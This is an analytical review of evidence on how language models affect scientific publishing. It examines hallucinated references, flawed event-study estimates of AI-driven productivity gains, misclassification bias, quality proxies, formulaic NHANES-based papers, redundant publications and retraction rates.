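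Language models can also take credit away from real co-authors. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models without web search to fill in missing references. When the models named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was correct 97.1% of the time, but the author list was correct only 51.7% of the time. The models usually gave the right first author and invented the others. Audits that check only whether a title exists count these references as sound.

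### What the count reveals about AI use

Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 77% of biomedical papers from 2025 had some LLM-assisted text. In the *Lancet* audit, 0.2% of papers from that year had a fabricated reference. The estimates by Zhao and colleagues are much higher, but still imply that only a minority of papers are affected. The share with at least one hallucinated reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection.

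The number of hallucinated references depends on several things besides the number of people who use AI. Suppose 10% of papers take five references each from a language model, a fifth of those references do not exist, and authors catch 90% of the false ones. The expected number per paper is

$$0.10 \times 5 \times 0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.01$$

or 100 per 10,000 papers. If twice as many authors relied on models that invented half as many references, the count would not change.

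In the test of 26 models, the share of invented references ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. For the five models released in 2026, it was 35.3% overall. Claude Opus 4.8, which declined to give a reference about half the time, had the lowest rate. A tool that searches a database may invent far fewer references.

Zhao and colleagues found higher rates of hallucinated references in papers by small teams. On arXiv, last authors on papers with hallucinated references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. A field with many newcomers could therefore have more hallucinated references than a field that uses AI just as much.

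The timing suggests that people started using language models for references later than for prose. LLM-assisted text was already spreading in 2023, but hallucinated references rose most steeply from mid-2024. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), Topaz and colleagues point to the 100 to 200 days between submission and publication as an explanation for the lag, but that delay cannot explain the same pattern in preprints.

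Existing checks remove few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions pass moderation. When they compared bioRxiv preprints with the published journal versions, 85.3% of the unmatched references remained. Hallucinated references also become harder to count as other papers copy them. Zhao and colleagues treat a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it, so their estimate leaves out a hallucinated reference once enough papers have copied it.

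These counts miss careful use of AI and some careless use. For example, an author who asks a language model for references, confirms that they exist and cites them without reading them will pass all these checks, even if the cited papers don't support the claims.

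## Estimating whether AI raises researchers' output

Researchers who use language models carefully leave no invented references in their papers, but they may still write more papers. Most audits count a researcher's papers and also use them to infer whether the researcher uses AI, so people who publish a lot have more chances to be classified as users.

### Comparing AI users with everyone else

Hao and colleagues compared natural scientists who had published at least one AI-augmented paper with those who had not. The AI users published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives about 1.6 times as many citations per paper, so much of the difference in citations comes from publishing more papers.

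Confounders such as ambition or funding could explain some of the gap in output between scientists who use AI and those who don't. But a large gap can appear even if prolific scientists are no more likely than others to use AI in any given paper. Suppose 90 scientists publish two papers each and 10 publish 30 each. Every paper has a 1% chance of using AI, and AI has no effect on output. On average, about 1.8 of the 90 and 2.6 of the 10 will have at least one paper that uses AI. These AI users average 18.6 papers and everyone else averages 4.2, a ratio of 4.5.

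When Hao and colleagues kept only researchers who had published every year for at least five years, the ratio for papers fell from 3.02 to 2.40. This restriction removes people who wrote a paper or two and left science, but prolific researchers still have more chances to publish an AI paper.

The career results have a different weakness, which comes from how the team selected scientists. The team counts scientists as established once they have been the last author of a paper, usually the project leader's position in the natural sciences. AI users who became established took 7.33 years on average, compared with 8.70 for others. However, the analysis leaves out anyone still publishing after 2022. A scientist who started in 2015 can therefore appear in it only by becoming established within seven years, while one who started in 1985 could have taken 20. AI users come mostly from recent generations,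 so their average would be shorter even if AI had no effect on their careers.

AI papers also had smaller teams, averaging 1.99 junior scientists instead of 2.89, and 3.58 established ones instead of 4.01. AI may be doing work that junior scientists used to do. But AI papers also probably involve more analysis of existing data, which has always taken fewer people than running a laboratory.

### What early-career matching fixes

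Hao and colleagues tested whether rising scientists were simply more likely to adopt AI. They compared 11,019 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar records up to then but never adopted it. In the tenth year, the AI users published 9.61% more papers and received 24.45% more citations. The difference in papers was about a twentieth of the original 202% gap.

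Matching removes differences visible in a scientist's first three years, such as early productivity, but not those that appear later, such as a move to a laboratory with plenty of data and money.

It also creates a new problem, because the comparison group had to publish no AI papers for the rest of the period, which is more likely for people who publish little. Suppose that after identical starts, half of all scientists settle at two papers a year and half at six, and each paper again has a 1% chance of using AI. Over the next seven years, 87% of the slower group but only 66% of the faster group will publish no AI papers. The scientists who never used AI then average 3.72 papers a year instead of 4, so the AI users appear 7.5% more productive although AI has no effect. This kind of selection could account for much of the 9.61% advantage that Hao and colleagues attribute partly to AI itself.

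### An event study of preprints

Kusumegi and colleagues used a design that compares researchers with their own earlier output. Their event study worked as follows:

1. A detector estimated the share of LLM-written text in each abstract posted after ChatGPT's release and flagged abstracts above a threshold.
2. The month of an author's first flagged preprint became the adoption month, or month 0.
3. A regression compared the author's output in each other month with output in month −1, relative to similar authors whom the detector never flagged.

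The regression adjusts for each author's average output, so stable differences in talent or ambition do not affect the estimate. The team also removed papers in the core AI fields, which were growing quickly for other reasons. After authors adopted AI, their output was 36.2% higher on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN.

### How the first flag creates a gain

In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) show that this way of dating adoption produces a gain even when language models have no effect. Let *p* be the probability that the detector flags any one paper. The probability that a month with *n* papers contains a flag is

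$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.3, that probability is 30% for a month with one paper and 66% for a month with three, so adoption months tend to be unusually busy. The months before adoption are unusually quiet because none of their papers was flagged. If one had been, the adoption date would have been earlier.

If an author's papers arrive at random, at a steady average of μ a month, the size of the distortion is easy to derive. Flagged papers arrive at a rate of μ*p* and unflagged ones at μ(1 − *p*), independently of each other. Before the first flag, only unflagged papers can appear. Afterwards, both kinds can. The adoption month contains the usual unflagged papers plus at least one flagged one. Expected output is therefore

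$$\text{month before: } \mu(1-p) \qquad \text{month 0: } \mu(1-p)+\frac{\mu p}{1-e^{-\mu p}} \qquad \text{later months: } \mu$$

The event study measures the logarithm of later output divided by output in the month before:

$$\log\frac{\mu}{\mu(1-p)} = -\log(1-p)$$

An author who averages 0.5 papers a month, with *p* = 0.3, is expected to post 0.35 papers in the month before the first flag, 1.43 in the month of the flag and 0.50 in each month after it. Comparing the months after the flag with the month before it shows a spurious gain of 43%, or 0.36 on the logarithmic scale, although the author's habits never changed.

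The comparison group does not remove this spurious gain. Authors whom the detector never flagged have no flagged papers in any month, so the selection lowers their output equally before and after the supposed adoption date. A perfect detector would not remove the gain either, because it would still be −log(1 − *p*), with *p* now the true share of papers that used a language model.

Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors for whom adopting AI had no effect on output, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. Standard tests on the months after adoption found a significant gain in 99.8% of runs. When adoption dates were random, the tests found one in 4.9% of runs, about the rate expected by chance. The team also reran the original code and plotted the result for month 0, which the published chart had left out. Output jumped sharply in that month, as the derivation predicts.

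### Placebo tests on real papers

The critics then rebuilt the arXiv analysis, replacing the detector with rules that carry no information about AI use. They also ran the detector on data from before ChatGPT.

| What triggers "adoption" | Average effect afterwards (log scale) | Equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| First abstract flagged by the LLM detector | 0.36 | 43% |
| First abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find" | 0.37 | 45% |
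| First paper flagged at random | 0.30 | 35% |
| First abstract flagged by the detector, 2020–2022 | 0.11 | 12% |

Using the words "data", "paper" or "find" does not make authors 45% more productive, so a gain of this size cannot count as evidence that language models raise output. The version in *PNAS* adds a placebo that inverts the treatment, with similar results.

Randomly flagging 10%, 20% and 30% of papers gave effects of 0.16, 0.31 and 0.44, while the formula predicts 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36. The measured effects are probably larger because researchers post papers in bursts, so the months without a flag have even fewer papers than the formula assumes.

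The spurious gain grows with *p*, so it can also create false differences between groups. Kusumegi and colleagues found gains of 43.0% to 89.3% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 23.7% to 46.2% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. They interpret this to mean that language models most help researchers who find writing in English hardest. That may be true, but if the detector flagged 30% of papers in one group and 10% in the other, the spurious gains would be 43% and 11%.

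Renault and colleagues do not claim that language models have no effect on output, and they did not try to separate the real and spurious parts of the original estimate.

### The reply

The original team attempted that division in August 2026. In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the artefact is real but argue that it is too small to explain their results. Their main objection to the placebos is that the size of the artefact depends on the rate of random flags, which the critics chose. At its looser threshold, the detector flags a paper if more than 10% of the abstract's text looks LLM-written, and it flagged 14.7% of papers. Its flags gave an effect 0.119 larger on the log scale than random flags at the same rate, which is a gain of about 13%. At a stricter threshold of 50%, the detector flagged 5.4% of papers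 and the difference was 0.183, or about 20%.

The reply calls the artefact small relative to the measured association, which is hard to accept at the looser threshold. The original arXiv gain of 36.2% is 0.31 on the log scale, so if 0.119 is the excess, the artefact accounts for about three-fifths of the estimate. The team argues, fairly, that the excess is conservative. Random flags also land more often on authors who became more productive, so if language models did raise output, the placebo estimate would include some of the real gain.

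The team also tried designs that remove the artefact. The last column of the table gives the results of the same method on data from before ChatGPT.

| Comparison | Estimated gain | Before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Authors flagged in 2023: output in early 2024 against early 2022 | 17.3% or 25.1%, depending on the threshold | −0.9% or 0.0% |
| Authors with a first flag against authors with equal output that month and no flag so far | 7.0% | Not significant in any month |
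| Dating adoption by the most LLM-like 0.2% of papers, against the least LLM-like 0.2% | 15.3% | None, or negative |

The second comparison is the most convincing. If two authors post the same number of papers in a month and neither has been flagged before, an uninformative detector would flag one at random, so flagged and unflagged authors would have had similar output in earlier months. The 7.0% figure may be too low, because some authors in the comparison group adopt language models later. The first comparison has no control group, so anything else that changed between 2022 and 2024 could contribute to its result.

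A fourth analysis related an author's output in each quarter to the share of their papers from the previous quarter that were flagged. All three measures of LLM use were positively associated with output. The placebo estimates were not significant, but they were too imprecise to be reassuring. One of them was −0.101, larger in magnitude than the corresponding real estimate of 0.071.

The exchange leaves good evidence that AI use is associated with higher output on arXiv, by somewhere between 7% and 25%. It does not support the original figures of 36% to 60%, and the bioRxiv and SSRN estimates used the same dating rule as the arXiv one. The association may not be causal, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a postdoctoral researcher about to apply for jobs might both finish more papers and use ChatGPT to help with them.

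### Users hidden in the comparison group

While the dating rule exaggerates the effect, a detector that misses users understates it, because it counts them as non-users. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 77% of biomedical papers from 2025 had some LLM-assisted text. Suppose a detector flags 30% of these papers, all of them correctly. Of every 100 papers, 70 are unflagged, but 47 of those also contain LLM-assisted text. Only 23 of the 70, about a third, were written without it.

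If users and non-users differ by some amount, and the detector's misses are random, the flagged and unflagged groups will differ by only a third of it. With prevalence π and a flagged share *s* that contains no errors, the formula given earlier for random classification errors becomes

$$\text{measured difference} = \text{true difference} \times \frac{1-\pi}{1-s} = \text{true difference} \times \frac{0.23}{0.70} \approx 0.33 \times \text{true difference}$$

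A true difference of 0.6 papers a year would appear as 0.2. The dilution also gets worse as adoption spreads, so a constant effect would appear to shrink. A study using the same detector, which catches 39% of assisted papers, would have measured 87% of the true difference in 2023, when prevalence was 19%, and 60% in 2024, when prevalence was 52%.

Misses can distort the estimate more when they are not random. Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models*, prove that a before-and-after comparison of two groups can have the wrong sign when some members are in the wrong group. Suppose the flagged authors gain 10% from language models, while the hidden users, who edit the models' text more skilfully, gain 20%. If hidden users make up two-thirds of the comparison group, that group gains about 13%, and language models appear to reduce output by about 3%.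 Misclassification can also undermine the usual assumption that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the treatment (*Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment*, 2022).

### A 72% gain in the social sciences

*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025; revised October 2026) gives the largest recent estimate. It covers journal articles in economics, psychology and the other social sciences, so the objection that extra preprints might never pass peer review doesn't apply. The paper starts with 65 suspected markers of AI-assisted writing and keeps the 12 words whose frequency at least tripled between 2021 and 2025. It counts an author as an assisted writer if these words made up a larger share of the author's titles and abstracts in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2022.

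The team matched 53,709 assisted writers with as many other authors who had similar publication records before ChatGPT. The assisted writers published 19% more than their matches in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. The authors had averaged 0.64 articles in 2022, so the 2025 difference amounts to almost half an article a year. In the team's alternative analyses, the estimates for 2025 ranged from 52% to 88%.

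This design has no adoption date, so the formula for the first-flag artefact does not apply, but the classification still depends on output. If an author's earlier abstracts contained none of the 12 words, a single occurrence after 2022 classifies that author as an assisted writer, so someone with five later articles has more chances to be classified this way than someone with one.

The resulting bias could be large. Suppose every author averages a constant 0.64 articles a year and none used the 12 words before 2023. Suppose also that the chance of an abstract containing one of them is 5% in 2023, 15% in 2024 and 30% in 2025, regardless of who wrote it. As in the study, the sample includes only authors who published at least once after ChatGPT's release. The "assisted writers" would then appear to publish 5% less than the others in 2023, 31% more in 2024 and 105% more in 2025, even though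 AI had no effect on their output. The apparent gain rises because later articles are more likely to contain the words, so they have more influence on who is classified as assisted. Matching authors on earlier output does not prevent this.

These marker rates are invented, so the example does not show how much of the 72% is spurious. Repeating the analysis with 12 ordinary words, or with random flags whose frequency rises in the same way, would measure the spurious share. One of the team's checks reduces the problem by classifying authors only from articles they wrote alone, while still counting all their articles as output. With this change, the estimated gain for 2025 fell to 52%. In another check, the vocabulary in the assisted writers' abstracts became about 10% more varied relative to that of their matches. This supports the claim that their writing changed, but doesn't show whether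 the change led to more articles.

Filimonovic and colleagues also checked whether the comparison group had been exposed to AI through co-authors. When they excluded authors who had worked with an assisted writer before ChatGPT, the estimate for 2025 rose to 81%. Excluding anyone who had ever done so raised it to 88%. They suggest that comparison authors were benefiting from their co-authors' use of AI, but note that the exclusions also change who is in the sample. The second exclusion in particular removes productive people, because authors with more articles have more co-authors.

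Larger teams raise the number of papers per person even when the total number of papers stays the same. If 100 researchers write 50 papers in pairs, each has one paper. If they write the same 50 papers in teams of three, they average 1.5 each. The assisted writers had 17% more co-authors in 2025 than the comparison suggests they would have had otherwise. Dividing each paper's credit among its authors would remove this source of growth. Single-author articles, which are unaffected by team size, increased by 36%, but that estimate uses the same classification of authors.

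### Counting papers without identifying users

Comparing the total number of papers before and after 2022 avoids misclassifying researchers, because it doesn't require classifying them. Bekkerman and colleagues made this comparison in five fields and several world regions. Output grew faster after 2022 in computer science and physics, which they associate with language models. In mathematics, growth was strong only in Asia, where it had been strong since 2015 and accelerated slightly.

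The number of biomedical papers also rose sharply in 2023, especially in Asia. The team attributes the rise mainly to recovery from a slump in 2022 that the pandemic probably caused. In an event study with a 2022 baseline, such a recovery could easily look like an effect of ChatGPT.

An estimate of how much AI raises individual authors' output should be compatible with the growth in their field's total output, although that total cannot show what caused a change. If half of a field's authors increased their output by 72% and the others' output did not change, the field would produce 36% more papers, unless the extra output came from larger teams.

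### Shocks to access

A better comparison needs a measure of exposure that doesn't depend on how much someone publishes, such as a university's record of who held a ChatGPT licence or a survey that researchers answered before the auditor began counting their papers. Neither removes selection bias, since eager researchers may be the first to request a licence. Sudden changes in access come closer to an experiment because they affect people regardless of their plans. Kusumegi and colleagues used the launch of Bing Chat this way to study researchers' reading, but not their output.

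Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was another such shock. The available studies measure its effect on programmers, whose work on the code-sharing site GitHub is time-stamped. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses the hourly output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered, while the use of tools to bypass the ban increased.

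Other analyses of the same ban reached different results. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that access to ChatGPT raised the productivity of open-source developers by 6.4%. It also describes an analysis that found no significant overall effect, but an improvement among less experienced users who lost access. The ban lasted only weeks, and papers take months or years, so even a clear result for code would be weak evidence about papers.

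Bans are also weak shocks because people evade them. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in some countries, including China and Russia. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) searched preprints for ChatGPT's characteristic wording and found that use by August 2023 was 7.7% higher in the restricted countries than elsewhere. Use was also higher in the restricted countries when the comparison included only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Comparing output between restricted and unrestricted countries would therefore not measure the effect of ChatGPT.

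Even a ban that people partly obey is hard to learn from. The effect of AI use is

$$\frac{\text{change in output due to the ban}}{\text{change in AI use due to the ban}}$$

If a ban reduced the share of researchers using AI from 50% to 40%, and using AI raised a researcher's output by 20%, average output would fall by less than 2%. Ordinary fluctuations could hide a change that small. Estimating the effect of AI use would also mean dividing the change in average output by the 0.10 change in the share of users, which would magnify any error in the measured output change tenfold.

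Another limitation of using outages is that people keep what they have learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a call-centre study in which workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than before it was introduced. Comparing outages with normal days would therefore miss part of the assistant's effect.

### Experiments

Random assignment solves the selection problem, and experiments on short tasks consistently find that AI saves time. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that generative AI reliably speeds up professional, legal and academic writing, often by a lot, but has mixed effects on quality. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 55.8% faster. In another experiment, consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were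 19% less likely to reach a correct solution.

Faster writing raises output by less than these figures might suggest, because writing is only part of research. If writing takes 20% of the work on a paper and AI halves it, the total work falls by 10% and a researcher can finish 11% more papers (1/0.9). To finish 72% more, the researcher would have to save 42% of the total work. Even if AI made writing instantaneous, writing would have to take up at least 42% of the work to save that much. Larger gains are possible if AI also helps with code and analysis, or if researchers use it to clear a backlog of unfinished papers, though the gain from clearing a backlog is temporary.

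The largest randomized experiment on researchers did not count papers. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, randomly divided 31,020 arXiv preprints from early 2024 into two groups and emailed AI-generated feedback to the authors of one group. Within a month, those authors had posted 0.005 more revisions per paper, an increase of 12.55% over a very low base. (A randomized experiment at ICML, a machine-learning conference, concerns peer review.)

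Wang and colleagues also followed authors who had shown little sign of using language models before. Over the next year, the estimated share of LLM-written text in their abstracts averaged 15.0% among those who had received feedback and 14.2% among the rest. The detector makes mistakes, but random assignment should spread them evenly over both groups.

The emails nudged a random group of authors towards language models, but they changed use too little to measure the effect on output. Even if going from no LLM-written text to entirely LLM-written text raised output by 36%, a difference of 0.8 percentage points would produce only 0.3% more papers. An experiment on output would have to change AI use far more and last long enough for projects to reach publication. It would also need a comparison group that did without language models, which is hard to recruit now that most researchers use them.

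## Measuring the quality of what is published

Counting papers doesn't show whether the extra ones that language models help people write are good or worthless. No database records quality, because judging one paper properly can take an expert hours. Auditors therefore use proxies for quality, but language models can change what each proxy measures.

| Stand-in | Why it might reflect quality | How language models can change its meaning |
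|---|---|---|
| Publication in a reviewed venue | Referees turn down weak papers | Polished prose may help weak work through, and more submissions leave less time for each |
| Review scores | Experts assess the work | Reviewers may mark down prose that sounds like AI, or have AI write the review |
| Citations | Researchers cite what they find useful | A language model may pick the references |
| Retraction | Journals withdraw seriously flawed papers | Fluent fakes may attract less suspicion, while known AI use may attract more |
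| Replication | Sound results hold up when others repeat the work | AI can write code that reruns perfectly, whatever the result is worth |

Citations can favour weaker work even when no language model is involved. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, describe three papers that used a US health survey to link low vitamin D to depression. A more careful analysis of the same survey found that the link disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and access to food. Together, the three papers had about 15 times as many citations as the more careful one. Retraction doesn't reliably stop citations either. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that 53% of 397 retracted papers were cited by a work published at least a year after the retraction.

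Replication is the best of the five if it uses new data. Rerunning the original code is much easier, but it only checks the calculation. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes an AI system that produces social science and health studies in 20 to 25 minutes, for about a dollar each. Every study comes with scripts that anyone can rerun, but rerunning them would not distinguish false findings from true ones.

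### Complex prose and publication

Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether complex writing still goes with good research when a language model can supply the complexity. They used the Flesch Reading Ease score, which the appendix to *More Versus Better* gives as

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher scores mean easier text. A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores 59.6, and one with 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores 12.3. Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the sign, so higher numbers mean more complex writing.

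Word length has a large effect on the Flesch Reading Ease score. In a 200-word abstract, replacing ten short words such as "show" and "use" with "demonstrate" and "utilise" lowers the score by 8.5 points, about as much as adding eight words to every sentence.

The team used publication in a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024 as a proxy for the quality of preprints posted since the start of 2023. More complex preprints were more likely to have been published if they showed no sign of a language model, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. This reversal appeared on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and also among the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, where the team used reviewers' scores instead of publication. Renault and colleagues' objection to the team's output estimates does not apply here, because this analysis does not estimate when an author began using a language model.

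Timing is unlikely to be the main reason that more complex assisted preprints were published less often. It could produce this pattern because a preprint from January 2023 had 17 months to get published, while one from May 2024 had about one. Suppose that half of the assisted preprints are from early 2023, are written fairly plainly, and have a 40% publication rate, while the other half are from early 2024, are more complex, and have a 10% rate. More complex preprints would then be less likely to have been published overall, even if complexity made no difference within either period. But the results held after adjusting for month and field, and all ICLR submissions had the same deadline.

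Reviewers' suspicion is harder to rule out. *LLM or Human?* (2026) found that readers struggle to tell human from LLM-assisted abstracts, and warns that merely suspecting AI use can lower their opinion of a text. If ICLR reviewers disliked prose that sounded like ChatGPT, the AI-assisted papers with the most elaborate prose would have scored worse even if the research was just as good. AI reviewers may react differently. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that they did not penalise authors for disclosing AI assistance, but did penalise fully AI-generated papers. An experiment could separate style from substance by giving human reviewers the same research in plain and polished versions.

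Complexity may also reflect how much of the text the language model wrote. An abstract drafted entirely by the model will have more of the model's style than one in which it corrected a few sentences. The reversal could then mean that authors with weaker papers rely more on language models. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal for promotional language and for clauses built on "-ing" verbs, but both are common in LLM prose, so these checks don't rule out this explanation. Comparing papers with the same estimated share of LLM text would help. They conclude that complex LLM language "often disguises weak scientific contributions", which is plausible, but a correlation doesn't establish it.

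A management journal's own records support the same conclusion. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to *Organization Science* rose 42% after ChatGPT's release while the quality of the writing fell, and that AI-written text accounts for nearly all of both changes. (Rediff's *AI Impact* (2026) misreports the 42% as the increase in AI use.) According to the Organization Science AI Task Force's *More Versus Better, Part III*, editors rejected most AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers. This evidence usefully includes rejected papers, but the editors also saw the prose, which may have influenced their decisions. The journal's measures of writing quality also include the Flesch score, which is lower for complex prose, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues treat the same complexity as a traditional sign of merit.

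*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* examines 69,209 health informatics articles and reaches a more favourable conclusion, that LLM assistance was not simply a mark of lower quality. But the comparison covers only published articles, so it leaves out any weak LLM-assisted papers that journals rejected.

### Formulaic papers from open datasets

Mass-produced papers share a template, so they are easier to recognise in bulk than one at a time. Paper mills, which sell manuscripts to researchers, have probably long used ready-made sentences, changing only the technical terms, according to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. A language model can reword every sentence, but the title often still shows the study's design, which links one predictor to one disease in one dataset.

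In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (2025), Suchak, Aliu and colleagues looked for this design in papers based on NHANES, the US survey behind the vitamin D example. NHANES collects data through interviews and examinations of around 10,000 people in each two-year cycle, and anyone can download the data. They searched two databases for titles that contained "NHANES", a form of "correlation" or "association", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". Two researchers then screened the results and kept papers that linked a single predictor to a health condition.

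The search found 341 papers, about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to October 9. Only two of the 25 papers from 2014 to 2020 had a primary affiliation in China, compared with 292 of the 316 from 2021 on.

A single paper of this kind may contain no obvious error. The trouble is that if researchers test 100 useless predictors, about five will reach the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05 by chance. Suchak and colleagues found 28 papers that each linked something different, or in one case the same thing again, to depression. They treated these as 28 tests in one study and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank *k* at which the *p*-value is no greater than

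$$\frac{0.05\,k}{28 \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{28}\right)} \approx 0.00045\,k$$

and keeps every result up to that rank. The 13th smallest *p*-value was 0.002, below its limit of 0.006. The next two were 0.008, above theirs, and no later result met its limit, so 13 of the 28 survived.

That number depends heavily on the method. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction leaves out the sum in brackets and would keep all 28, because the largest *p*-value, 0.044, is below its final limit of 0.05. Suchak and colleagues chose the stricter version because NHANES variables are related to each other. However, the 28 include only published tests. If researchers had tried 200 predictors and published only the 28 with significant results, even the milder correction would keep only 13.

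Of the *p*-values from the 28 papers, 12 were below 0.001, three were between 0.001 and 0.01, and 13 were between 0.02 and 0.044. Real effects tend to produce more values near 0.005 than near 0.03, and chance alone would spread them evenly. A cluster just below 0.05 therefore suggests selective reporting, although the sample is small.

Researchers can also get a statistically significant result by choosing which years to analyse. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, ten used only some of the available years. Two of them examined the index's link to diabetes, one with data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although data existed for 1999–2020. Some of these choices may be justified, for example because the survey collected a variable only in certain years.

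The search did not measure AI use, but AI cannot have started the surge, because the 33 papers from 2022 were already eight times the earlier average and ChatGPT was not released until 30 November that year. Free software packages could already download and analyse NHANES data. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* describes how a group could correlate every variable with every other, which doesn't require a language model. AI may well have sped up the later growth by taking over the writing, which was most of the remaining work. Finding LLM-assisted text in these papers would not prove that it did, since Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that most recent biomedical papers contain some. A better test would compare formulaic papers with others from the same journals, countries and months.

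### Duplicates and other datasets

Maupin and colleagues looked for NHANES papers that repeated one another. They matched titles against lists of 217 predictors and 162 outcomes, then checked by hand for papers that tested the same pair in the same national population. They found 411 redundant papers, 12 of them from 2022 and 198 from 2024. Six papers published within a year linked the same diet and lifestyle score to kidney disease.

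This surge in redundant papers is not by itself evidence that people bought authorship from the same hidden sources, though the team sees no other plausible explanation. If researchers chose topics independently, accidental duplicates would grow with the number of possible pairs of papers, so twice as many papers would produce about four times as many duplicates. Formulaic papers rose nearly sixfold over those two years in Suchak and colleagues' search, which would raise accidental duplicates about 33-fold, but redundant papers rose only about 17-fold. The team also added topics it knew from recent literature to its lists, which would make recent duplicates easier to find.

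Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, extended the search to 36 health datasets. They counted the OpenAlex articles that named each dataset in the title or abstract, fitted a forecasting model to the counts for 2014–2022, and flagged datasets whose 2025 count was above the forecast's 95% range. The nine flagged datasets included NHANES, UK Biobank and FAERS, the US database of suspected drug side effects. Together, the nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast and three times the 2022 figure. Papers matching "genomics", the control term, grew by a factor of 1.4.

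Titles also became more alike. Among papers using CDC WONDER, a US public health database, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69%.

OpenAlex lacks many abstracts, and the search can find a paper without one only by its title. The search could therefore exaggerate the growth in NHANES papers, because the share of matching papers with the survey's name in the title doubled, from 21.5% to 43.4%. But if 40% of papers had no abstract and all the others named the survey in their abstracts, this would inflate the growth by only about 11%, far too little to explain the 140% increase.

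Spick and colleagues call the 11,577 papers "low-value publications", but they did not assess the papers individually, and some of the growth may reflect new data. They also acknowledge that they can't distinguish paper mills from individuals using language models. Growth took off in 2023 for NHANES, in 2024 for FAERS, and mostly in 2025 for CDC WONDER. A general effect of ChatGPT would probably have reached all the datasets at about the same time, so the staggered timing suggests that templates spread from one dataset to the next.

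*Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that the publishers PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider studies based on NHANES alone. This will make future counts of published NHANES papers harder to interpret, because a fall could mean only that authors have moved to other datasets or journals.

### Retractions

Castro-Torres and colleagues compared retraction rates for papers that used AI as a method with rates for other papers, adjusting for publication type, language and period.

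| Domain | Fields where AI papers had the highest retraction rate |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | All |
| Health sciences | All except veterinary science |
| Life sciences | 6 of 10 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4 of 17 |

In dentistry, the retraction rate was 0.92 per 1,000 for AI papers and 0.44 per 1,000 for papers using other methods. In education, the gap was 12.3 per 1,000. The paper's abstract says that AI-supported research has substantially higher retraction rates, but doesn't mention that this isn't true of most physical sciences.

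The comparison does not adjust for publisher, which could matter more than any other factor. After buying the publisher Hindawi, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill articles. Suppose one publisher retracts 10% of its papers and all others retract 0.05%. If 2% of AI papers and 0.5% of other papers appear with that publisher, the retraction rates will be 2.5 and 1.0 per 1,000, even though each publisher retracts AI papers and other papers at the same rate. In *Retractions of publications in radiomics*, a study of a field that extracts data from medical images, 16 of the 20 retracted papers were from Wiley.

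Retraction notices also seldom give AI as a reason. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* (Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, 2026) examined 335 retracted journal articles about AI. Only two of the notices mentioned that the authors had used AI to prepare the article, while most cited compromised peer review, alone or in a list of possible faults. About 82% of the articles had appeared in special issues, which guest editors often run. More of the articles were from 2022 than from any other year, and ChatGPT could not have written most of the ones from that year. Although the articles were about AI, the study does not show that AI caused their retraction.

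Retraction Watch's database has a separate label for computer-aided or computer-generated content. Sokolov (2026), in *Computer-generated content as a structural cause of journal retractions, 2020–2026*, found it on 23.6% of retractions in 2025, when none came from Hindawi, so the problem extends beyond that publisher's clean-up. Journals retract a far smaller share of all papers for this reason.

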